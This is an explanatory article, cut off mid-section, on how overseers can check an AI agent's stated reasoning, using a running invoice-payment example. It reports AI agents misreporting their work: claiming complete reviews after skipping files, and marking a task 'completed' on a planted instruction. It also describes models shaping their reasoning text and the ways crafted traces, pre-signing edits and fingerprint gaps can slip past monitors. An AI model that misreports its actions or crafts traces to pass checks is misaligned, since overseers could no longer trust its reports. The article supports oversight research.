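# Checking an AI agent's stated reasoning: attestation, crafted traces and language models as verifiers

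## What a reasoning trace is and what a check on it can establish

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tool calls, for example to send a payment, edit a file or run a program. Current models write out their reasoning in mostly ordinary language before they act, and often between actions. People and programs can read, sign, store and test that text, and much of AI oversight now consists of doing so. How much this achieves depends on three things that are easily confused: what the text is, who influenced it, and which of its properties a given check tests.

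*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from an environment, keeps state over several turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes the environment through tools or messages to other agents. An agent's run leaves two records. The reasoning trace is the text in which the agent sets out its reasoning, usually called the chain of thought. The action record is the log of tool calls and of what the environment returned. Papers use these terms differently. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for the action record, while *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) counts tool logs as a form of written-out reasoning. From here on, "trace" alone means the reasoning text.

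A verifier is a person, a program or another language model that accepts or rejects a trace or an action. People cannot read everything, so language models do much of the reading. Sanayei and colleagues tested their verifier on a hundred personal-assistant runs, and the median run had 53 logged events and 20 tool calls. A busy company might have thousands of runs a day. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, language models already work as monitors in AI companies, outside organisations and governments.

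Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute. In *Loss of Oversight*, they treat monitoring only an agent's actions, and not its reasoning, as a minimum. This works when a harmful action is plainly incriminating, but they rate the chain of thought as the most informative signal now available. Monitoring actions alone offers little protection when an agent pays a supplier, since a fraudulent transfer looks much like an honest one. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that reading the chain of thought will miss harms that take no complex reasoning, and paying an invoice takes very little. This limitation is also growing. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks its GPT-6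 Astra model can complete with no chain of thought at all "is greatly expanded".

### Raw reasoning, summaries and later explanations

A verifier often receives text that differs from what the model produced. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in model reasoning, distinguishes raw reasoning, the model's own text passed on for software to read, from a summary, which is not verbatim and which the provider controls. Its survey of providers found that, as of March 2026, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral gave developers the raw text, OpenAI and Google gave summaries, and xAI gave neither. The survey also lists Anthropic as a provider of raw reasoning, but according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model summarizes the reasoning, and the newer Claude models return no reasoning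 text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and supplies a summary on request. For its open-weight models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how whoever hosts them can pass the raw text on.

So an outside verifier of the strongest public models mostly reads a paraphrase. METR received raw chains of thought from several developers in a pilot assessment, under agreed terms, and Davies and Bearman want that kind of access for qualified third parties generally. For everyone else, summarising adds a step that can change or omit parts of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, summarisation keeps the key ideas. Someone checking payments would need to know whether those include a passing line about an unconfirmed account number, and can't tell from the summary.

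Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, addressed to the person watching rather than produced as reasoning, and even these reach the developer in summarised form. Other explanations are written after the event. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) builds them from the action record, using the agent's next action to infer whether it treated a requirement as settled and requiring every positive assertion to carry a pointer to the log. Such an explanation is easy to audit, but it reconstructs the commitments that the behaviour expressed, and a model can behave in the same way for quite different reasons. If one instead asks the agent why it made a payment, the answer is new text generated after the payment.

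### Who may craft a trace

A crafted trace is one that someone wrote or selected so that a verifier would accept it, regardless of what the action does. A trace selected for this purpose counts as crafted even if every sentence in it is true.

The operator, meaning the company or person who runs the agent, has the easiest access to the trace. An operator who must satisfy an auditor can edit the log, or run the agent ten times and hand over the cleanest trace. In the second case, the trace is unaltered and any signature on it is genuine.

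A crafted trace may also come from the agent's own model, without anyone having intended it. Developers increasingly use a verifier's verdicts as rewards in training. Sanayei and colleagues point out that a verifier that takes an agent's claims at face value will then reward convincing but false reports of success, and the model learns to produce more of them. Davies and Bearman collect the developers' latest findings on a separate question, how far a model can shape its reasoning text on purpose. OpenAI found this ability substantially higher in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessors, Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found none in Gemini 4 Argon once it allowed for the length of the text. Having the ability does not show that a model uses it against its overseers, as Davies and Bearman also note, but a model without it could hardly do so.

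Finally, an outsider may control something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a database entry. Chu describes how a document an agent retrieves in a routine search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. The outsider never touches the log, because the model itself writes the trace from material the outsider prepared. A tamper-proof log would preserve that trace exactly as the model wrote it.

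### Four properties of a trace

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department pays suppliers. An invoice arrives with different bank details from the supplier's last one. Company policy requires the agent to confirm any such change with the supplier, by calling the number in the supplier record, before it pays. The agent pays, and its trace contains four sentences: "The invoice matches the order. The bank account is new. I called the number in the supplier record and the supplier's accounts office confirmed the change. Policy permits the payment."

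A trace is authentic if it comes from the stated source and nobody has altered it. It is valid if each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. Nwadike and colleagues define validity in nearly the same way, as steps that are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) uses a weaker standard. A panel of language models judged whether each trace was consistent and moved coherently towards its solution, and passed 2,452 of 3,376 traces. A coherent text can still contain a wrong inference, so a trace labelled "valid" in that dataset may not meet the definition above.

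A trace is grounded if its factual claims match both the world and the action record. Both matches are needed because an agent can correctly look up a record that is itself wrong. A trace is faithful if it reports what led the model to its action. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the output changes. They also stress that a faithful trace can still be incorrect. Usage of "faithful" also varies. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) uses it for reasoning in which documents, tool outputs or observations support each step, which is closer to groundedness. The difference matters because there is considerable evidence that models leave out their real reasons, and checking the support for their stated reasons would not reveal the omission.

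None of the four properties implies any of the others. For each property, the table gives a payment trace that has it but lacks the other three.

| Property that holds | The trace |
|---|---|
| Authentic | The model's own unaltered text. It misstates the invoice total, draws a conclusion that does not follow, and names a reason that played no part in the payment. |
| Valid | A clerk's substitute, written a day later: a tight argument from an invented phone call, unrelated to why the model paid. |
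| Grounded | A clerk's substitute made up of true facts about the supplier, which neither justify the payment nor influenced it. |
| Faithful | A clerk's rewording, passed off as the original. It still gives the real cause, a misread due date, from which it wrongly infers that no call was necessary. |

In every row the money may or may not reach the supplier. Whether an action is harmless depends on the action and its effects, and a text can have all four properties or none without showing whether the action is harmless. The harm also cannot always be found in a single step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that an agent can take harmful actions and still reach a correct final state, and Chu observes that harm can arise from a combination of actions even when the agent had authority to take each one. Ten payments just under an approval limit would be an example.

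### Five versions of one payment

The four sentences of the invoice trace can stand, word for word, at the end of five quite different stories.

1. **Someone altered the trace after the payment.** The model's text had a fifth sentence, recording that the accounts office wanted the payment to wait for a letter. The letter, when it came, corrected the account number, and an employee of the operator deleted the sentence. What remains is true and coherent, but it is not the trace that the model produced.
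2. **The reasoning is valid but starts from a false supplier record.** An outsider had got a false telephone number into the record. The agent called it and a stranger confirmed the change. The action record shows the call and the answer, so the trace agrees with the log and disagrees with the world.
3. **The stated reason is not what moved the model.** The call took place and the real supplier confirmed. But the invoice also carried a note demanding payment the same day, and the model would have paid on the strength of the note whatever the call had brought. This time the account is genuine and the payment does no harm. The next one may.
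4. **The trace reports a check that never ran.** The action record contains a lookup of the telephone number and then the payment, with no call between them.
5. **Every statement is true and honest, and the payment is harmful.** The record was right, the call took place, the accounts office confirmed, and the model paid for the reasons it gave. The clerk who answered had substituted a private account for the firm's. Policy calls for a confirmation and is silent on the name of the account holder, so nobody had a duty to look it up.

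A verifier that has only the trace sees the same four sentences in every version, so it cannot tell the versions apart, however well it reads them. It also needs a protected copy of the original text for the first version, a source outside the company's own database for the second, and experiments on the model for the third. In the fifth version, the trace has all four properties. Its last sentence is strictly correct, since policy did permit the payment. If the model had written that the account belonged to the supplier, the trace would have been ungrounded, and someone might have caught it.

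The missing phone call is the easiest to expose, because the action record is enough to show that no call was made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of similar failures, in which coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, includes a case much like the invoice. The evidence of an independent verification could not be retrieved, and the agent, following a planted instruction to report success, recorded the verification as "not\_completed" and the task as "completed". *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives graders a checklist for such cases, which includes tracing every specific figure to an actual retrieval and looking for planned steps that the agent skipped without saying so.

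Sanayei and colleagues turned this sort of comparison into a procedure. One model investigates the run and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate component fetches the source, compares exact values mechanically, and sends matters of interpretation to another model call, which is given only the claim and the cited passage. A claim fails if its source cannot be found. The researchers then planted faults, including fabricated claims, in recorded runs and paired each faulty run with a clean one. Across 637 pairs, the system caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. On a separate set of human-graded runs, the full system scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of real failures caught with the share of flags that were right. A judge using the same underlying model, but given only the agent's final response, scored 0.65. The environments were simulated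 and most of the faults were planted, but the gap is still good evidence that an agent's own account is a poor substitute for the record. The procedure would do little about the false telephone number, because there the error is in the record itself.

### False acceptance and false alarm

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes something it should reject, and a false alarm when it rejects something it should pass. Many papers use the term "false positive", which can mean either error, so a low false-positive rate may mean few false acceptances or few false alarms. In most work on monitors, including *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), "positive" means that the monitor raised a flag, so a false positive is a false alarm. In papers on judges that mark answers right or wrong, "positive" often means that the judge accepted the answer, so a false positive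 is a false acceptance.

Judging a verifier requires both rates and some idea of how common bad cases are. Suppose the 97% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate above carried over to payments, which nobody has shown, and that ten payments in ten thousand were fraudulent. The verifier would stop nearly all ten, but also about two hundred honest payments. Only about one flag in twenty would be real, and the staff who review the flags would soon expect them to be false alarms.

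Both terms also depend on what the verifier is supposed to reject. If its job is to judge the trace, it is correct to pass the fifth version of the payment, with the dishonest clerk, and to reject the third, where the stated reason was not the real one. If its job is to judge the payment, passing the fifth is a false acceptance and rejecting the third is a false alarm.

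## Attestation: proving where a trace came from

In the first version of the invoice payment example, an employee deleted a sentence from the trace after the money was sent. To catch the deletion, an auditor needs evidence that was created during the run and that the employee could not alter. Attestation provides this evidence as a signed statement that a given program, model or check produced a given record.

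Attestation relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an operator hashes and signs each trace as it arrives, an auditor can detect later edits by anyone without the key. But the auditor may not trust the operator, who holds the key and could edit a trace and sign it again. Remote attestation addresses this by keeping the signing key in hardware that the operator cannot open.

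### Remote attestation step by step

The hardware is a trusted execution environment (or enclave), a region of the processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or modify. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as follows.

1. The operator loads a program f into the enclave. The platform computes a hash of the program, known as its measurement, m.
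2. The program takes a public input x and, if need be, a secret input s, and produces an output r = f(x, s).
3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r), which commits it to that input and that output.
4. The platform puts m and d into a document and signs it. A chain of certificates leads from the signing key back to the platform's maker, such as Amazon or Intel.
5. The verifier checks the signature, compares m with a measurement computed from the program's published code, and compares d with a hash of the x and r it has received.

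A bad signature means someone altered or forged the document. If m is wrong, a different program ran, and if d is wrong, someone changed the input or the output afterwards.

For the invoice, f would be the program that runs the agent, x the invoice, and r the payment order together with the full trace. Once the employee deletes the sentence, the hash of the altered record no longer equals d, so the auditor knows that the record has changed. The text cannot be recovered from a hash, so the auditor would need a stored copy of the original to learn what the sentence said, and could use d to authenticate that copy.

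The protection depends on what f puts into r. If f commits only the payment order, the employee can rewrite the trace at will and all the checks still pass. The checks also need a document to examine. If the operator loses it, an auditor who doesn't know that every payment should come with one won't notice that it is missing.

The auditor now has to trust the maker of the platform instead of the operator. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, note that physical side channels can leak an enclave's contents, and that a host can feed an enclave an older saved state unless the program guards against it. They add that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A matching measurement is reassuring only to someone who can rebuild the program exactly from its source code, and who has audited that code or trusts a person who has. Their own trusted program has 851 lines,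 far fewer than an agent with its tools and libraries. When they planted ten violations in it and had two off-the-shelf coding agents audit it, one agent found eight and the other found all ten.

That program addresses a risk that arises before the operator signs a trace. Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that passes requests to one of several providers. The router sees everything in plain text, so a dishonest one can rewrite a tool call on its way back to the agent, and could rewrite a trace the same way. The operator would then sign the altered trace without knowing. Xie and colleagues moved the relaying part of a router into an enclave, which the client checks before sending anything. This blocked all four classes of attack that had succeeded against an ordinary router and added about six milliseconds to each request.

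### Proving that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for a different customer, one who uses someone else's agent and has only the developer's word that a guardrail is running. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. The measured program f is a public wrapper that contains the guardrail. The enclave loads and measures the wrapper before taking in the developer's private agent as the secret input s. Everything the agent receives or sends passes through the wrapper. The customer gets the response with a fresh attestation document and can confirm, without seeing the developer's prompts, that this guardrail ran on this response.

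Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1 with an enclave rented from Amazon. They then tampered with a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. The checks caught every change. This confirms that the parts work together correctly, but it is an easy test because the cryptography almost guarantees the result. A harder test would be a private agent that exploits a flaw in the wrapper from inside the enclave. They mention this attack but did not simulate it, and suggest limiting the private part to prompts, with no executable code.

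Responses and guardrail checks took 25 to 38% longer in the enclave. Producing the document added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole runtime in memory.

The guardrail performed much worse than the proof. On a dataset of toxic and harmless chats, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, scored an F1 of 0.56 on unsafe content. It missed 46% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. Each missed item could have gone out with a valid proof attached. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their proof should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". They add that a malicious developer can study a public guardrail and look for ways past it.

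Another gap is that both the agent's model and Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a routing service. The document therefore attests only that the wrapper sent the text and acted on the answer it received. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust that the services in between returned Llama Guard's actual answer.

### Records of a whole run

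An agent that pays suppliers calls a model, a supplier database and a bank, all on machines with different owners, so no single enclave covers the run. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework called Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), in which an execution trace consists of the agent's outputs, its tool calls and their results. An Agent Identity Document lists the agent's components and the kind of proof each component's output must carry. The verifier checks each output against that document, whoever hosts the agent. Grigor and colleagues distrusted hosts because developers had already impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

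For calls that involve a password or other secret, the researchers favour Web Proofs, in which a notary vouches for the encrypted exchange between the host and a web service, and the host can later reveal selected parts of it. For public data such as prices, they find that a relay in an enclave is often enough and has less overhead. Neither method requires changes to the web service, and the overhead grows with the length of the exchange rather than the size of the model. Web Proofs typically took less than three times as long as a direct call. The researchers combined both methods in a trading agent that produces a proof for each decision.

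VET assumes that the outside services behave as specified. If an outsider has planted a false telephone number in the supplier database, a Web Proof will correctly show that the database returned that number. The host can also delay or suppress outputs, because the guarantees apply only to results that arrive.

*Verifiability-First Agents*, an anonymous workshop submission, works at the level of single actions. A wrapper sits between the agent and its tools and issues a signed receipt for each call:

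R = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, t, σ⟩

The receipt holds an identifier, the name of the tool, hashes of the arguments and of the result, the time, and the signature of a separate signing service. The receipts go into a log that accepts additions but no changes, and the signing service rejects any action that bypasses the wrapper. If the agent never called the supplier, the log would contain no receipt for the call. Because the receipt contains only a hash of the arguments, the auditor needs the stored arguments to see which number the agent dialled, and can use the hash to confirm that they are the originals.

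The design also lets an auditing program challenge the agent to justify an action, and the system signs the answer. The signature proves only that the agent gave that justification when asked.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format so that auditors can read records from different vendors. The proposal is still some way from becoming a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The current version, 01, is dated 31 August 2026. Internet-Drafts expire after at most six months, and the February version carries the standard notice that they may be cited only as "work in progress". Minutes of the IETF's 126th meeting record a presentation on verifiable agent conversations to a working group called vCon. One participant suggested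 widening the charter to include such work once the group had met its current milestones.

A record in this format holds messages, tool calls, tool results, system events and, where available, reasoning, all under one signature. If a model provider withholds the raw reasoning, the entry may contain only an encrypted copy. The record can then be authentic, but Birkholz and colleagues note that auditing the reasoning depends on the provider's cooperation. This matters particularly for payments, because the payment card industry's security council, in guidance they quote, asks for logs, "where possible", sufficient to audit the reasoning process behind an AI system's output.

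According to Birkholz and colleagues, a signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not guarantee that the contents are truthful or reveal changes made before signing. The format requires software that writes a record during a run to sign it only at the end or at set checkpoints, so there are intervals in which an edit leaves no mark. An employee who deleted the sentence during such an interval would escape detection, as would one who had stolen the signing key, since forged records would then look genuine. The signer also sets the timestamps and can backdate them, so the draft proposes using an outside timestamping service or a public log. An agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries, so the record names the recording tool separately from the agent. The draft presents the scheme primarily as a means of detection, with prevention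 secondary.

### Which model wrote the text

A Web Proof can show that a trace came from a provider's server, but the provider might have run a different model from the one it advertised. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the published weights, the numbers that make up a model. Providers usually substitute models to save money, since a smaller or more heavily compressed model is cheaper to run. *One Token Is Enough* tries to identify a model by which numbers it tends to give when asked for a "random" one. This may reveal which model a service usually runs, but an auditor with one disputed trace needs evidence about that particular trace.

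One approach is to run the model again. This is harder than it sounds, because small rounding differences between machines, or between busy and quiet moments on one machine, can send the text down another path. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input, with no randomness in the choice of words, gave 80 different outputs. Their solution is for the provider and the verifier to share the random seed. At each step a model assigns a score ℓ to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The software adds random noise g, scaled by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

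t = argmax_i (ℓ_i + T·g_i)

With the same seed, the noise is identical, and only rounding can cause a difference. The verifier feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model in one go, which is faster than generating it, and works out which token t̂ it would have chosen at each position. If the provider's token t\* differs, the verifier records how far short it fell:

δ = (ℓ_t̂ + T·g_t̂) − (ℓ_t\* + T·g_t\*)

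More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. A single mismatch is weak evidence, so the verifier caps δ, averages it over many tokens and compares the result with scores from honest machines. This test distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

The method is well suited to catching a substituted model, but less suited to catching the employee. A deletion in the middle of a trace should misalign every later token with the noise. But if the employee cut only the last sentence, the remaining tokens would all match until the marker that ends the reasoning, and one mismatch can easily go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of tokens.

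Activation fingerprints require less text. A model's activations are the long lists of intermediate numbers it produces as it processes a text. The provider sends a compressed version of them, the fingerprint, and the verifier recomputes it to check for a match. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. But they stress that a provider can write any text, pass it through the right model and send a perfect fingerprint. A match proves that the model could process the text, which is true of any text, but doesn't show whether the model wrote it. This weakness matters a great deal for crafted traces, because a clerk's substitute for the real trace would pass.

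Replay requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and checking a fingerprint requires the first two. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, observes that a customer of a closed model never has them. A receipt from the provider is no substitute because it is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". If the model runs in an enclave, the customer must trust the chip maker instead, and Song notes that this option does not cover some of the chips that large providers use. For closed models, that leaves zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which hides them and fixes them like a sealed envelope. It then proves that the committed weights produce a given reply from a given request.

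The obstacle has been how long proofs take to generate. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that one system needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. They repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 18 days. That estimate looks far too high because it counts a separate pass for each token, whereas a proof made afterwards can cover the finished text in one pass. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, which comes to about 13 minutes for the same answer.

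Proving has become faster since, though the systems prove different things and run on different hardware. *Sable* reports proofs 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's, partly because of a faster processor, but its system does not yet offer zero knowledge. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), by two employees of a company that intends to use the method, saves work by proving only a sample of the model's blocks. Song's system also samples. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) shows that full proofs are still slow on ordinary processors, even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The table gives figures for late 2026. Those for *Seal, Then Sample* and the earlier system FlashProve come from Song's summary.

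| Work | What it proved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large reading 16 tokens, on a CPU | About 104 and 526 seconds |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, without zero knowledge | 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token |
| FlashProve | A 400-billion-parameter model | About 72 times as long as the model takes to read the text |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 5 of 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B, without zero knowledge | 1,259 seconds |
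| Song | One reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, by sampling | 450 seconds of proving, 570 in all, and 11 to check |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a much faster method that replaces some of the cryptographic guarantee with an assumption about how well a model's internal values can be told apart. Committing to a whole run took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on a 7-billion-parameter model.

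Song's 570 seconds are about 103 times what the reply itself took. A provider could keep the extra computing roughly equal to the computing used to serve replies by proving about one reply in a hundred, chosen at random after it had committed to all of them. That would deter a provider from habitually swapping models, but it does less for the auditor of one suspicious payment, because the payment's trace will probably not be in the sample. Hidden reasoning also adds to the work. The 450-second run contained no completed block of it, and an earlier proof of a reply with 116 tokens of hidden reasoning took 3,878 seconds in all, on a weaker graphics card and with more samples.

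Song designed the proof and its tolerances to catch providers who save money on computing. By default, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the tokens would make proving take 6.6 times as much computation, and a long trace with one reworded sentence would still pass. The proof is tied to the exact reply, so a reply altered afterward will fail the check. But a provider that edits the text before the proof is made can change much of it without being caught. The proof also does not cover whether tool outputs are true. Nor does it cover summaries of the reasoning written by another model, which are what most outside verifiers get to read.

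### What a genuine signature leaves open

A signature covers only the signed statement. Suppose a language model reviews the invoice payment and its operator signs the verdict "approved". The signature shows that the model gave this verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong. Language models sometimes make mistakes merely because of how a trace is worded. Signatures from several reviewers show only that they all gave the same verdict.

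Proofs about committed weights have the same limitation. They establish that the reply came from the committed model, but that model may be badly trained or contain a hidden backdoor. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) demonstrate in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof about private weights also doesn't show that a large model produced the reply.

None of these methods stops an operator from running the agent ten times and handing over the cleanest trace. A public log might help if the operator had to register each run before it began. The log would then show nine abandoned runs for one invoice, and the operator would need to explain them.

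An authentic record can also be reused in the wrong context. The agent's reviewer may have approved the supplier's March invoice, and somebody may present that approval again in April. Jin and colleagues allow a version of their document that commits only to the output, d = Hash(r), for cases where the link to the input doesn't matter. It matters here because "approved" alone would fit any invoice. For live connections, Xie and colleagues have the enclave include a fresh random number and the current session's key in the signed document, so that an old document can't pass for a new one. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found that the authentic, encrypted reasoning blocks returned by major model providers were not tied to their conversations and could be reused in others. The providers fixed this by binding each block to its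 session and model. For a payment, the hash should cover at least the invoice number, the amount, the account number and a random number chosen by the auditor, so that March's approval fails the check in April.

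## Validity: reasoning that follows step by step and still ends in harm

Even if the auditor holds the genuine trace and every signature on it is good, the agent may have reasoned badly, so the auditor also needs to know whether the reasoning is valid. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. "All suppliers are honest, this man is a supplier, so this man is honest" is valid, but its first premise is false, and a company that relied on it could lose money. Logicians call a valid argument with true premises "sound", though computer scientists use that word for a guarantee about verifiers.

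### The payment to the thief as an argument

In the second version of the invoice payment, the agent confirmed the new bank account by calling a phone number that an outsider had planted in the supplier record. Written out in full, its reasoning has five premises and two inferences.

1. The invoice matches an open order.
2. The invoice gives a new bank account.
3. If an invoice matches an order but gives a new account, policy permits payment once the supplier has confirmed the account on the number in the supplier record.
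4. Whoever answers that number speaks for the supplier.
5. The agent called that number, and the person who answered confirmed the account.
6. Therefore the supplier has confirmed the account on the number in the supplier record (from 4 and 5).
7. Therefore policy permits the payment (from 1, 2, 3 and 6).

Line 6 applies a general statement to one call. Line 7 uses modus ponens, which derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Both inferences are valid, so a checker that tests only the inferences would be right to pass this argument. But line 4 is false, because the number belongs to the thief, and the money goes to him.

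The agent never stated line 4 in its trace. It wrote that the supplier's accounts office had confirmed the change. If it had written that "someone answered and confirmed", a strict checker could have objected that nothing showed the person on the telephone was from the accounts office. Because the agent stated the office's confirmation as a fact, the reasoning has no gap. The same mistake can therefore appear as a missing premise or a false one, depending on the wording, and a test of validity can find only the missing premise.

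### A missing exception and a changed rule

Line 3 can also be wrong. Suppose the company's written policy also requires a manager to approve the payment if anyone has changed the supplier's telephone number in the past thirty days, and the agent omits this requirement when it quotes the rule. Line 7 still follows from the rule as quoted, but line 3 misstates the company's policy.

Changing a few words can do the same damage. If the agent states the rule as "once the supplier has confirmed the account by telephone", it may call the number printed on the invoice, which the thief supplied. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in programming. Someone slips a rule exempting certain variables from a security check into a coding assistant's instructions, and the assistant writes a plausible justification for leaving the check out.

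A checker that has the full policy can compare it with the trace and detect the missing clause. If the thief has edited the copy of the policy that both the agent and the checker read, the comparison will not reveal the omission.

### Translating a trace so that a program can check it

Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, can check every inference in a mathematical proof, but only after someone has written the proof in a formal language. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) presents a lighter version of this method for ordinary reasoning. A language model translates the trace into a small formal language, and a program checks as much of the translation as it can.

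1. A language model reads the task, without the trace, and lists the facts, the standing assumptions and the constraints. Some constraints must hold throughout and others only at the end.
2. A second call to the model receives the task, the list and the trace, and rewrites the trace as a series of steps. Each step names the facts and earlier steps it relies on. A step that calculates carries a formula, and a step that deduces names a rule of inference.
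3. A program confirms that no step relies on a later one, reruns every formula, and tests each constraint that it can evaluate.
4. A language model judges what is left, including whether each deduction follows from its stated premises and whether the conclusion follows from the steps.
5. If any check fails, the model that wrote the trace receives the number of the faulty step and an explanation, and tries again, up to five times.

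The first call omits the trace because a translator that has read it might leave out the constraint that the trace violates. Merging the two calls lowered the score by one problem out of thirty on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and by six percentage points on a route-planning task. It raised the score by about one point on puzzles about family relationships.

Zhong and colleagues measured the system mainly by how many more problems a model solved with its help. When one Qwen model did both the reasoning and the checking, its score rose from 25 to 27 out of 30 on AIME, from 60% to 89% on route planning, and from 36% to 70% on the family puzzles. On the puzzles, an older method in which the model drafts questions to check its own answer did just as well. Some weaker models gained even more on AIME and route planning, but the stronger Qwen model did the checking for them, so part of the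 improvement may have come from its help.

The mechanical checks mattered most where there was something to calculate. On AIME, the program handled 81% of the checks on calculations, and replacing it with a language model's judgement reduced the score from 90% to 83%. On the family puzzles, it handled only 3%. A payment trace is mostly about who confirmed what to whom, so it resembles the puzzles far more than the AIME problems. A language model would therefore judge most of its steps.

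Zhong and colleagues also tested the verifier by itself on school mathematics problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark of worked solutions in which people have marked the errors. The verifier had a false-acceptance rate of 9.7% and a false-alarm rate of 11.4%.

**When the translation is wrong.** A correct translation of the company's rule, including the clause about recent changes, might be:

permitted = matches_order and confirmed and not number_changed_recently

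If the translator drops the last condition, the program will correctly evaluate a rule the company does not have. A translator can also accidentally strengthen a trace, for instance by writing "the supplier confirmed" where the agent wrote only that someone answered. Zhong and colleagues asked a language model to rate translations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 where the verifier had reached the right verdict and 7.55 where it had not. Because the difference is small and the rater was a language model, these ratings are weak evidence of how often translation causes a wrong verdict.

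Full proof assistants have the same weakness. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that Lean can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that found 4,833 problems, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove.

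VeryTrace treats the facts in the task as indisputable. That is reasonable for a school problem, whose author sets the facts, but an agent's task may include whatever the supplier database returned. The false telephone number would then enter the list of assumptions as a fact. The trace can also add to the list, because the second call instructs the translator to combine the assumptions from the task with any others it finds in the trace. The later audit checks whether each assumption fits the context, which by then may already contain it. An agent could therefore support line 4 by writing it down as an assumption. The experiments do not show how often this would happen, since they used traces from models that were trying to solve the problem and none written to mislead the checker.

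### Scoring each step

Another way to check steps is to train a model for the purpose. A process reward model reads a question q and the steps s so far, and gives the latest step a score, usually between 0 and 1:

r_i = PRM(q, s_1, …, s_i)

It learns from solutions whose steps have been labeled by people or by an automatic procedure. It requires no translation, and unlike a general language model asked to judge a whole trajectory, it can point to a particular step. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate solutions and as rewards in training. Using them as rewards is much more demanding, because the model being trained will produce more of whatever scores well.

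Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested openly available process reward models from two families, Skywork and Qwen. A Skywork model estimates the solution's chance of success at each step, so the researchers used its last score for the whole trace. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used its lowest score. They then applied pressure at three levels.

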